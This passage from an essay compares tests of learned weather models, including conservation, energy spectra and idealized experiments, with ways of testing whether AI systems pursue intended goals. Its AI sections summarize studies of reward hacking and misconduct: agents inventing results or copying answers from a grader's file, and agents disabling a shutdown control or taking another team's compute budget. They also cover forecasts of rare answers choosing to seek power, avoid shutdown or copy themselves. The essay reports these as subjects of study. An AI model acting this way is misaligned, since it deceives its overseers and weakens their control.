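
The order of the options also matters. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare seven kinds of moral violation, two at a time, and say which was worse. Each model made twelve sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking at least weakly, meaning that for every pair the model gave the higher-ranked violation at least even odds. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. After averaging over all twelve sets, four of the five models showed a tidy ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets. The averaging had therefore created this order, unlike the balance in Bris's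 winds, which was real and which averaging revealed.

A pass rate of 36 out of 60 sets is not far from a rate of circles below 1%, because each set contains many triples. Seven kinds of violation form 35 triples, and if each triple had an independent 1% chance of forming a circle, about 30% of sets would contain at least one. Wasson and colleagues found circles in 40%. If the choices were coin tosses, only about one set in 400 would have no circles. Both results therefore show a good deal of consistency in the models' choices. The effect of presentation order is a more serious problem, because the order in which two options appear has no bearing on which is worse.

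Some circular preferences may come from a model using several rankings. Suppose a model uses one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, chosen at random for each choice. Each ranking is transitive, but the model will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that no single ranking with random noise could explain the choices of seven models, and that a mixture of rankings often predicted them better. They take this as a sign of plural preferences. However, some of the models needed several rankings even to compare the populations of American cities, which is a factual question, so needing several rankings does not necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values.

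A utility function should also predict choices about new outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A more attractive version should never win less often than a less attractive one, so win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fail because they dip from 0.50 to 0.48. On average, 59.5% of these seven-point curves passed. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores at all three sizes.

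This test is strict, since one small dip among six steps fails the whole curve. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of them went the right way or stayed level. The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its average win rate changed little from the weakest version to the strongest.

Even a utility that predicts a model's choices well may have little effect on what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the same models writing tasks framed as a competition and promised each model that, if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in its own ranking. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2%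 of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could write better when the prompt called for it. The models may have discounted the promises, but promises to fund harmful causes did lower the quality of their work.

Other studies have found evidence of more stable preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and some preferences were common across models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' decisions in scenarios were highly stable when the prompt was reworded, but their descriptions of their own values were less stable. Language models probably have regular preferences over some choices, but a utility function fitted to one kind of question poorly predicts their behavior in other settings.

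### Coherent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent could pass all of these checks and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose an agent's utility in the coin game is its distance from the left-hand end of the level. Its preferences are transitive, so no trader could lead it through a circle of trades, and it values an even chance of ending at 0 or 100 exactly as much as ending at 50. It would still run past the coin. Any other goal that assigns a number to each outcome would pass too, because preferences that follow such numbers are always transitive. Passing the checks therefore doesn't show which goal the agent pursues. If the goal is a proxy, greater coherence may even make things worse, since the agent will pursue the proxy more effectively.

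*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its audit of models that turn a person's description of their preferences into data. Passing the audit does not show that a model represents the person faithfully. Wasson and colleagues likewise treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

One reply is that a failed check is still informative. If a system really prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function fits its choices, so it is not pursuing any one stable goal over those outcomes, whether the intended goal or a hidden proxy.

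I would accept this reply only for the outcomes in the test.

A model can give incoherent answers across 500 unrelated outcomes and still pursue one narrow goal consistently. The coin-game agent, for example, runs to the right-hand end every time, though it has no preferences about unrelated things such as pet parrots. A model can also fail a consistency check for a peripheral reason, such as a habit of picking whichever option comes first. Similarly, the weather model HRES fails to conserve water although it contains the equations of motion.

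### Invariance to a proxy

An invariance check, unlike a coherence check, refers to a particular goal. Let G be the action that the intended goal recommends, P the action that the proxy recommends, and A the action that the system takes. If the system pursues the intended goal, then

A ⟂ P | G

which means that, for every action a and every combination of g and p that can occur,

Pr(A = a | G = g, P = p) = Pr(A = a | G = g)

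Once we know which action best serves the intended goal, learning which action best serves the proxy should not help us predict what the system does. We have to control for the intended goal because, in training, even a perfect coin-seeker's actions match the proxy.

For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin on one side and a door at one end. In training, the door is always on the same side as the coin. The developers want the agent to fetch the coin but worry that it has learned to head for the door. To test this, they place the coin and the door independently, run 100 trials of each arrangement, and count how often the agent goes to the right.

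| Trials out of 100 in which the agent goes right | Door on the right | Door on the left |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin on the right** | 96 | 58 |
| **Coin on the left** | 42 | 4 |

In the two arrangements that occurred in training, the coin and the door are on the same side, and the agent goes towards them 96% of the time. When both are on the right, it goes right in 96 of 100 trials. Moving only the door to the left lowers that count to 58, and moving only the coin lowers it to 42. With 100 trials per arrangement, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14, so the agent responds to both the coin and the door. An agent with the same training record that sought only the coin would go right in 96 trials when the coin is on the right and in 4 when it is on the left, wherever the door is.

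The coin and the door always appeared together in training, so the developers had to create the missing cases, which correspond to the empty cells in the coin game's two-by-two table. To do that, they first had to suspect that the system might be pursuing the door instead of the coin.

An agent that moves at random also satisfies the condition, much as a motionless atmosphere satisfies geostrophic balance, so a useful test must also require the action to change when G changes. Moving the door must not change G, because an agent that wants the coin has good reason to take the door into account if it opens onto a shortcut to the coin.

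Fluri and colleagues describe invariance as a simple form of consistency check and test it in chess, where the rules determine what should stay the same. Rotating the board doesn't change who should win if the position has no pawns or castling. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions and compared the evaluations given by Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Each large change means that at least one of the evaluations is wrong, even if no human could say what the right evaluation is.

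Invariance is closer than coherence to a physical constraint because it rules out some goals, while coherence rules out none. Conservation of mass excludes forecasts in which air disappears, and invariance to the door excludes agents that head for the door, even if they do so consistently. Conservation laws in physics also follow from invariances. Energy is conserved, for example, because the laws of motion do not change with time.

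An invariance check can expose a dependence only on something the tester varied, whereas the total mass of dry air exposes a leak whatever its cause. Suppose the software that draws the corridor always puts a faint glow around the coin, and nobody has noticed. An agent that follows the glow will go to the coin's side wherever the door is, so it will pass. Developers can randomize the door, the lighting and the wall colour, but the glow will keep moving with the coin until someone separates them. The check can also miss a model that recognizes the test and behaves differently elsewhere.

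A more thorough search for inconsistencies helps only once the tester knows which changes should not affect the result. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for chess positions that Leela evaluated inconsistently, and found up to nine times as many failures as with a random search. They could set up that search because they already knew from the rules of chess that rotating the board should not change the evaluation.

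## Spectra: checking a forecast scale by scale

The conservation and balance checks on weather models mostly produced one number for the whole globe. Small weather systems barely affect such a number, because large ones hold nearly all of the wind's energy. A spectrum measures each scale separately, so a forecast with the right large-scale flow but no small storms will fail at the scale of the storms.

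### Energy at each scale

We can split any map of the wind into waves of different lengths. The wavenumber k is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so the wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by k. Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated the kinetic energy at each wavenumber for winds at 500 hPa:

E(k) = ½ · Σ_m ( |û(k,m)|² + |v̂(k,m)|² )

Here û and v̂ are the strengths of the eastward and northward winds in each wave, and m runs over the wave patterns that share the wavenumber k. Energy drops steeply towards small scales, roughly as the inverse cube of the wavenumber from k = 10 onwards. At that rate, wavelengths below 400 km hold only about 1% of the energy in that range. A forecast could lose all the energy at those wavelengths and its total energy would hardly change.

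The retention ratio compares the forecast with ERA5 at each scale:

R(k) = E_forecast(k) / E_ERA5(k)

An R of 1 means the forecast has the right amount of energy at that scale, and an R of 0.5 means it has lost half. Kasteleyn and colleagues define a model's effective resolution as the wavelength at which R falls below 0.5 and stays there for five wavenumbers in a row.

| Effective resolution, km | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
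|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 112 | 269 | 320 | 315 | 334 |
| 5 days | 112 | 486 | 870 | 315 | 726 |
| 10 days | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |

HRES and NeuralGCM score as well as their grids allow. The shortest wavelength in the comparison is 112 km for the models on a 0.25° grid and 315 km for NeuralGCM, whose grid is coarser. NeuralGCM stays at 315 km throughout, so it never lost half the energy at any scale it represents. GraphCast starts at about the same value, but after ten days it has lost half the energy at 1,127 km, on a grid with points 28 km apart.

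These figures depend on the 50% threshold. In a separate sensitivity analysis, GraphCast's ten-day value was 702 km with a 30% threshold, 1,251 km with 50% (a little above the main result), and 2,107 km with 70%. With a 90% threshold, NeuralGCM's value was 2,502 km, worse than Pangu-Weather's 1,668 km.

FuXi's effective resolution of 3,128 km is misleading for another reason. FuXi's winds have too much fine-scale energy, as noted in the discussion of their balance, even though a value this large would seem to indicate extreme blurring. R drops below 0.5 at long wavelengths and rises well above it at short ones. The effective resolution reflects only the drop, so the whole curve is a better guide.

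The result also depends on the reference. Compared with ERA5, HRES seems to create fine-scale energy, but this excess disappears against ECMWF's operational analysis, which contains more fine detail. The learned models score worse against that analysis because they reproduce the smoother fields they trained on.

A spectrum also contains no information about position. E(k) depends on the strength of each wave but not on where its crests lie, so a forecast could put every storm over the wrong ocean and still have a perfect spectrum.

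### Why blurring wins

Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to hit either of two neighbouring cells. A forecaster who puts the whole storm in one cell is exactly right half the time. The rest of the time, the forecast is 10 too high in one cell and 10 too low in the other, for a squared error of 100 + 100 = 200, so the average squared error is 100. A forecaster who puts 5 in both cells is always wrong by 5 in each, for a squared error of 25 + 25 = 50. The blurred forecast has the lower average error, although no storm of strength 5 will ever cover both cells. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error twice, once where it should have been and again where it should not.

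The blurring affects only the smaller scale. The average over the two cells is 5 in both the forecast and reality, but the difference between the cells is 10 in reality and 0 in the forecast.

If the storm has an 80% chance of hitting the left cell, the best forecast is 8 on the left and 2 on the right. The difference is now 6, so the forecast keeps some of the small-scale pattern. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the general rule. Take a quantity that varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast of it with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

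σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest when σ = ρ. Over many storms like the one in the example, with the likelier cell varying at random, the correlation between the forecast difference and the real one is 0.6, and the best forecast has 0.6 times the real amplitude. Energy goes with the square of amplitude, so it keeps 36% of the energy.

A model that minimizes squared error perfectly therefore has R equal to ρ² at every scale, and R falls below 0.5 where the correlation falls below about 0.71. Small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so the effective resolution coarsens with lead time. Subich and colleagues tracked a version of GraphCast during training and found that its amplitude at wavelengths of about 400 km soon settled close to its correlation with the truth. Training on longer rollouts increased the smoothing at long lead times. This probably explains part of the gap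 between GraphCast, which was trained on rollouts of up to three days, and Pangu-Weather.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) derives the same result for the whole globe and attributes the missing energy overwhelmingly to the loss function, regardless of architecture. Architecture may still matter, since *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) cites better spectra from a network that works on the full-resolution mesh throughout.

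A blurred forecast is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the mechanism. A forecaster who knew the equations of the atmosphere perfectly, but not its exact present state, would also produce a blurred forecast when minimizing squared error. HRES stays sharp because it steps the equations forward from a single starting state, so it puts each storm in one position even when that position is uncertain.

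### Training for detail

One repair is to change the loss. Subich and colleagues split the squared error at each scale into two parts:

(√P_f − √P_t)² + 2·√(P_f·P_t)·(1 − ρ)

P_f and P_t are the energies of the forecast and the truth at that scale. The first part penalizes the wrong amount of energy, and the second penalizes putting it in the wrong place. A model can reduce the second part by shrinking P_f, which is why blurring can lower the loss. Subich and colleagues replaced √(P_f·P_t) with the larger of P_f and P_t. With a true energy of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the ordinary loss is 0.80 for a forecast with the right amplitude and 0.64 for one with 0.6 times that amplitude. Under the new loss, the full-amplitude forecast still scores 0.80, but the weaker one scores 0.96.

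They retrained GraphCast briefly with this loss, using about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and report that its effective resolution in five-day forecasts improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures measure different faults. At a wavelength of 1,250 km, the original model had lost a quarter of its energy, a stricter cutoff than Kasteleyn and colleagues use. At 160 km, the retrained model begins to have too much energy.

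More energy at small scales could be noise, but noise unrelated to the weather would not explain what Subich and colleagues found in the retrained model. To test for noise, they grouped nine forecasts that started at 12-hour intervals and targeted the same moment. The retrained model's groups better represented the range of possible weather, while the error of their average hardly changed. The retrained model also stopped making tropical cyclones too weak, and its errors in their positions were no larger than before.

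*Vernier* (2026), a model of sub-kilometre surface wind, shows that the worry is reasonable. It was most accurate without a spectral term in its loss, but much of its fine detail did not represent real wind. Over flat ground, an embedding (a numerical description given to the model as input) explained 71% of the detail the model added at scales of 200 to 800 m. The developers added a penalty for excess energy at those scales.

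Another repair is to use a probabilistic model, which produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ in their random inputs. Many of these models are trained to minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the forecasts. For one cell in the 50–50 example, an ensemble that always forecasts 5 scores 5. An ensemble that draws 10 or 0 at random scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the CRPS favors the sharp forecasts.

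But this score treats each cell separately. A model that drew the two cells independently would also score 2.5 in each, even though half of its forecasts would contain two storms or none. Scoring the difference between the cells as well reveals the error, because the independent draws score 6.25 on it and the correct ones score 5. Similarly, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) reports that CRPS at a single scale did little to keep small-scale variability realistic. Scoring several scales improved it substantially, though not for every variable at every scale.

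### Realistic energy that does not move

Large-scale air flow is nearly horizontal, so it behaves roughly like two-dimensional turbulence, where small eddies on balance pass energy to larger ones. A spectrum at one moment shows how much energy each scale has, but not whether this transfer is happening. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) looked for the transfer in four probabilistic models by subtracting the spectrum at the start of a forecast from later ones. They ran 50 five-day forecasts with each model and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS. After 108 hours, the small scales in IFS-ENS had lost energy and the very largest had gained it.

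| Model | Amount of small-scale energy | Change over 108 hours |
|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS (physics-based) | Reference | Falls |
| FourCastNet 3 | Realistic | Near zero, with an artificial peak at about 400 km |
| AIFS-ENS (ensemble version of the AIFS) | Realistic | Rises |
| GenCast (from Google DeepMind) | Realistic | Rises |
| NeuralGCM-ENS (ensemble version of NeuralGCM) | Too low below about 570 km | Falls, but too little at the smallest scales |

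The three purely learned models pass the ordinary spectral test but fail this one, and the hybrid does the reverse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the random inputs to AIFS-ENS and GenCast add energy at small scales because the inputs are independent from one point to the next.

All the forecasts began on 26 June 2021, so the result needs repeating from other start dates. The change in energy at a given scale is also only an indirect measure of transfer, because small scales can lose energy to damping as well as to larger eddies. In NeuralGCM-ENS, random noise enters at the first step and the equation solver filters the shortest waves, so part of its realistic-looking fall in small-scale energy may be noise dying away. The rises in AIFS-ENS and GenCast are harder to explain as a side effect of the method. Calculating the energy flux between scales directly would be a better test than comparing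 spectra.

### When the diagnostic becomes the target

FourCastNet 3 was trained to produce a realistic spectrum, because its loss scores the forecast at every wavenumber. NeuralGCM-ENS's loss included wavenumbers only up to 80, and its forecasts have too little energy from about wavenumber 70 upward. In both models, the spectrum reflects the choice of loss at least as much as what the network learned about the atmosphere.

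Training models on the spectrum makes a realistic spectrum weaker evidence that they contain the mechanism. Suppose a model passes if its fine-scale energy is realistic, and that 90% of models with the mechanism pass, compared with 20% of models without it. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model contains the mechanism by 4.5. If developers train every model on the spectrum, the pass rates might rise to 99% and 95%, and a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.04, although a failure would still be informative.

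AIFS-ENS is an intermediate case. Its loss had no spectral term, so its realistic spectrum is stronger evidence than FourCastNet 3's. But its CRPS loss did not reward blurring, and the spectral test mostly checks whether a forecast is sharp.

Training on a diagnostic can still improve a model, as it did for cyclone strength in GraphCast. The best evidence of improvement comes from measures outside the loss. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, explain why these measures should test how the weather evolves. Their simplest example is an oscillator model that conserves energy exactly but runs at the wrong speed, so at times it puts the oscillator on the opposite side of its cycle. Spectra also miss this kind of error, because a wave that travels too fast has the same wavelength and energy as one that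 travels at the right speed.

They then searched ERA5 for patterns of wind, temperature and wave activity that predict how the circulation around the Arctic will change over the next ten days, and checked whether learned models reproduced these links. Across 672 patterns, FengWu had the smallest errors in temperature and wind. But Pangu-Weather followed the later changes in the circulation most closely from day four onwards, and by day ten FengWu followed them worst of the three models tested. Lassen and colleagues caution that the links are predictive but not necessarily causal. A test like this is also useful only if developers don't train their models on it.

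### Length, stakes and rarity

A spectrum needs an ordered axis that we can measure independently of the forecast, and a reference amount at each point along it. For an AI system, the axis could be the length of a task, the stakes or the rarity of a situation. The reference is easy for outright misbehaviour, since the right rate is zero everywhere. But nobody has a reference curve for most other behaviour, such as how often an agent should stop and ask permission.

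The length of a task chain is easy to measure, but its effect is hard to interpret. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave language-model agents tasks in which they could cheat, for example by inventing intermediate results, and linked the tasks into chains of up to seven. In chains of five, the average rate of cheating was 8.1% for realistic tasks and 2.3% for small, simple ones, so the rate depends on more than length. Longer chains also offer more chances to cheat. If each task carries the same independent risk, 8.1% over five tasks means about 1.7% per task, and the rate over seven tasks would reach 11% even if the agent's tendency to cheat stayed the same.

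Difficulty may be a better axis. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with ways to cheat in each. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and puzzles, though the individual rates are rough because each combination had only ten games. Harder games were not always longer, since the harder levels of the word game Wordle allowed fewer guesses.

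For questions about goals, the consistency of errors along an axis also matters. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines errors by length of reasoning and number of actions, and splits them into bias, which recurs across attempts, and variance, which does not. A stable proxy goal should mostly produce bias, so an agent that fails differently each time is more likely to be confused than to be pursuing such a goal.

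Stakes affect model behaviour too unevenly to serve as a scale the way wavelength does. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested twelve models in professional scenarios and found that they acted appropriately in 93.7% of high-stakes cases and 83.4% of low-stakes ones. But in 43 of 144 combinations of model, profession and value, the gap was more than 20 points, and in five of those the models did worse at high stakes. In one set of scenarios, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30.0% at high stakes. A curve of behaviour against stakes would therefore mostly reflect which scenarios the testers chose.

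For language models, rarity comes closest to an axis that can be used like spatial scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p that each of many prompts would produce an unwanted behaviour, and ranked the prompts by p. They found that −log p for the worst prompt tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a p of 0.1% and the worst in a thousand has a p of 1%. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives a p of 4.6% for the worst prompt in ten thousand and 13% for the worst in a hundred thousand. Developers can therefore use a test of a thousand prompts to predict behaviour that is unlikely to appear in the test itself.

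Jones and colleagues applied this method to multiple-choice questions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the bad option's highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 in the more important cases, where the bad option was never the likelier one in the small test. The method assumes that the prompts a model receives in use resemble those in the test, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it acts.

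Even so, the curve from Jones and colleagues is not a spectrum, because they rank prompts by the behaviour they are measuring, whereas wavelength doesn't depend on the forecast. The curve predicts how often the worst behaviour will occur but doesn't show which goal produces it.

### Averages without a spectrum

Averages also need to be broken down when the categories behind them have no natural order, unlike spatial scales. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's computing budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, a rate of 17%, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Three tasks accounted for 73 cases, a rate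 of about 10%, compared with 1.4% for the other four tasks. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models and tasks were tested.

When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Developers who looked only at the average, or varied only the stakes, would have missed the increase.

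Training on a diagnostic is a problem for AI agents too. Thaman found that models with almost no cheating on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, and suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can still find an honest solution. Making the test environment more secure cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing success on the tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had copied its answers from a file meant for the grader, and it solved the task honestly once it could no longer access the file. As with the mass correction in weather models, the improvement comes from a change outside the network, so it isn't evidence of what the agent would do if it found such a file again.

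## Idealized experiments outside the training regime

A program that replays the most similar day in the ERA5 record can pass conservation, balance and spectral checks, but it would fail if the forecast started from a state unlike any recorded day. An idealized experiment provides such a state, simple enough for theory to predict what should follow. Meteorologists have long compared physics-based models this way. Hakim and Masanam (2023) applied the method to Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*.

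### Holding the average atmosphere still

Their experiments start from ERA5's average atmosphere for a season. Averaging removes individual storms, so this state is smoother than any that Pangu-Weather saw in training. The model would still change it from one step to the next, and this drift would mix with the effects of any disturbance. Hakim and Masanam therefore measured the drift over one step and subtracted it from every step of the run:

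x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − d + f

d = N(x̄) − x̄

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere, N is one application of Pangu-Weather, x̄ is the average atmosphere, d is the one-step drift, and f is an optional push added at every step. A step lasts from one hour to a day, depending on which of the model's four networks is used.

If the run starts from x̄ without a disturbance, the next state is N(x̄) − d, which equals x̄, so the atmosphere stays at its average state. Any later departure from the average must come from the disturbance. Suppose the average temperature at some point is 10 °C and the model, starting from the average atmosphere, forecasts 10.3 °C, a drift of 0.3 °C. If a disturbance raises the starting temperature to 11 °C and the model then forecasts 11.1 °C, subtracting the drift gives 10.8 °C, so the disturbance has shrunk from 1 °C to 0.8 °C.

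For a small disturbance x′ = x − x̄, the equation becomes approximately

x′(t + 1) ≈ N′x′(t) + f

where N′ describes how strongly each output responds to each input near the average state. (Researchers can also compute such sensitivities directly, by gradient.) The experiments themselves used the full equation.

Each disturbance fades to zero at a set distance from its centre. In the real atmosphere, such a disturbance affects distant places only after waves or winds have carried it there. Nothing in Pangu-Weather's training enforced this delay, so Hakim and Masanam expected an immediate response all over the globe.

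In the weather record, a trough (a dip in the height of a pressure surface) east of Japan usually comes with other troughs and ridges thousands of kilometres away, because the same wave has been spreading for days. A model that had learned only that these features occur together might well add the distant ones as soon as it was given the trough alone. In Pangu-Weather, the signal instead spread outwards from its source in all four experiments. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so they probably didn't choose tests they knew the model would pass.

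However, a network that gave more weight to nearby points would also avoid an instant global response, whatever it had learned about weather. The shape and timing of the spreading signal are therefore evidence too.

### Four disturbances

In the first experiment, the push f warmed the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 K a day, from the surface to about 12 km. Matsuno and Gill's classical theory predicts that steady heating near the equator makes winds converge along the equator and a cyclonic circulation form on each side of it, towards the western end of the heated region. Pangu-Weather produced both features. It also produced a chain of highs and lows extending into the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, with larger amplitude in the north, where it was winter. The response grew smoothly. Maps of the response at 500 hPa use contours 0.3 m apart after five days and 20 m apart after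 twenty, when the largest anomalies exceeded 100 m.

The second experiment placed a trough east of Japan, at the start of the North Pacific storm track. Within two days, a surface cyclone formed east of the trough, as it should. By day four, the trough had grown into a packet of waves whose leading edge had reached western North America. The surface cyclone then lay almost directly beneath the upper trough, as it does in a mature storm. Smaller cyclones appeared behind the first one. They resembled polar lows, small storms that form when cold air moves over warmer water. In the average summer atmosphere, the same test produced much weaker cyclones and no polar lows.

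The third experiment kept only the dip in the 500 hPa surface and removed the winds and temperatures that normally go with it. Theory predicts that the air will first flow towards the low and then turn to the right (in the northern hemisphere) as geostrophic balance returns.

| Time | Height anomaly at the centre | Wind anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 m | None |
| 1 hour | −89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the low |
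| 3 hours | −74 m | About 10 m/s, towards the low but turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | −58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

Hakim and Masanam compare this timing with a Foucault pendulum, whose plane of swing makes a quarter turn in about nine hours at 40° N. That is only a rough standard, and the order of events is stronger evidence. The air first flowed into the low and then turned, whereas a network that pulled any strange input towards the nearest familiar state would probably have produced balanced winds at once. The model's networks for one, three and six hours gave a consistent sequence even though Huawei had trained them separately. Bonavita had found Pangu-Weather's unbalanced winds too weak in ordinary forecasts, but here the model produced such winds from a state that should generate them.

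When the low was on the equator, where the Coriolis effect vanishes, the air flowed straight towards its centre and turned more slowly. Signals travelled along the equator in both directions at about 20 m/s, typical of tropical gravity waves. In *Dynamical Tests For Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Models*, a 2025 talk, Hakim noted that this response was too localized and lacked long waves. It also jumped every three hours, with the largest jump at 24 hours, because the four networks are not exactly consistent with one another.

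In the fourth experiment, the researchers added areas of low pressure of different strengths to the tropical Atlantic in the average July to September atmosphere. Lows weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones grew rapidly into hurricanes. This agrees with the view that a hurricane needs a strong enough initial low to develop in time. When the researchers set the humidity to zero, a low that had grown rapidly in moist air decayed instead. This is the right result, because real hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour.

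### How strong the evidence is

Hakim and Masanam conclude from these experiments that Pangu-Weather encodes realistic physics, but the agreement is mostly qualitative. They compared the patterns with published theory and observations but set no numerical standard for passing. They chose the experiments by judgement and ran no physics-based model from the same starting states. This comparison might have missed an error as large as winds half as strong as they should be.

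Running the same experiment in a physics-based model is difficult because an unbalanced starting state sets off rapid oscillations. Hakim adds that physics-based and machine-learned models would inevitably differ in how they treat mountains, coastlines and heat exchange with the surface. He proposes that developers publish results from a standard set of physical tests alongside their error scores, since models with similar scores may behave differently on the tests.

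The master's thesis *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (Indiana University, 2026) supports this proposal. It repeats and extends the experiments on several popular models. All of them moved towards geostrophic balance when given an upper-level low without its winds, but most produced at least one unrealistic feature in the tests of wave growth. Overall, the results ranged from "qualitatively correct" to "physically implausible". The failures make Pangu-Weather's original results more informative, because they show that a skilful learned model does not pass such tests automatically. They also show that a model can learn how wind adjusts to pressure without learning how waves grow.

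### NeuralGCM, from single storms to warmer oceans

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) made some of the missing comparisons for NeuralGCM in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. They tested the model on storms lasting days, the effects of El Niño over a season, and oceans warmer than any on record.

For the storms, Chen and colleagues started forecasts from 526 real winter cyclones over the western North Pacific. The pattern of 500 hPa heights stayed close to the observed one for four days, with a correlation above 0.8. By day three, however, the strength and extent of the simulated cyclones were 50 to 63% too large. They trace this to an upper-level potential vorticity gradient that was about 1.5 times too strong.

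These were real storms, and some came from 2001 to 2018, the years NeuralGCM was trained on. Measured in units of the natural variation across the region, the average error in the 500 hPa heights was 0.38 for all the storms and 0.45 for those from 1979 to 2000. The gap between storms inside and outside the training years must be wider than this, because the 0.38 average includes both.

El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, is a natural counterpart to the tropical heating experiment. NeuralGCM reproduced the resulting pattern of upper-level highs and lows with a correlation of 0.86, compared with an average of 0.76 for physics-based climate models. However, it exaggerated the difference between the effects of El Niño and those of La Niña, a cooling of the same region.

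Only the third test used conditions far outside the training data. Chen and colleagues raised all ocean temperatures by up to 4 K, whereas natural year-to-year variation rarely exceeds 2 K in most regions. The table gives results from their 36-year runs.

| Global response per degree of ocean warming | Physics-based models, +4 K | NeuralGCM, +2 K | NeuralGCM, +4 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | +1.05 K | +0.97 K | +0.75 K |
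| Precipitation | +3.4% | +4.2% | +4.1% |

NeuralGCM also reproduced the extra warming high in the tropical troposphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains most weather. It did worse on the winds. Its southern hemisphere jet stream moved towards the equator by 0.64° of latitude per degree of warming, whereas in physics-based models the jet stream moves towards the pole by 0.38°.

In the tropics, NeuralGCM also cooled the lower stratosphere far more than the physics-based models did. The real stratosphere has cooled in recent decades, mainly because carbon dioxide has increased and ozone has declined, and the oceans have warmed over the same period. NeuralGCM receives ocean temperatures but no information about changes in carbon dioxide or ozone, so Chen and colleagues think it learned to associate warm oceans with a cold stratosphere. That association holds in the historical record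 but fails when an experimenter warms the oceans and changes nothing else.

### Right trends for the wrong reason

Other learned climate models make different mistakes in the same kind of experiment. Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, warmed the oceans by 2 K in NeuralGCM, ACE2-ERA5 (from the Allen Institute for AI) and cBottle (from NVIDIA), and compared the results with the same experiment in AM4, an American physics-based model. All four models increased global precipitation by about 3% per degree. Land should warm more than the ocean, for well-understood reasons, but only NeuralGCM came close to AM4 on this. In ACE2-ERA5, some land regions warmed and others cooled. In cBottle, the warmed planet gained so much energy that its oceans would have heated up without limit if their temperature had not been fixed.

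The network probably succeeded with precipitation because it had learned that warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air. Zhang and Merlis point out that today's atmosphere already contains this relation. A network can learn it by comparing warm places with cold ones. The experiment was out of distribution in overall ocean temperature, but much less so in the local link between temperature and moisture.

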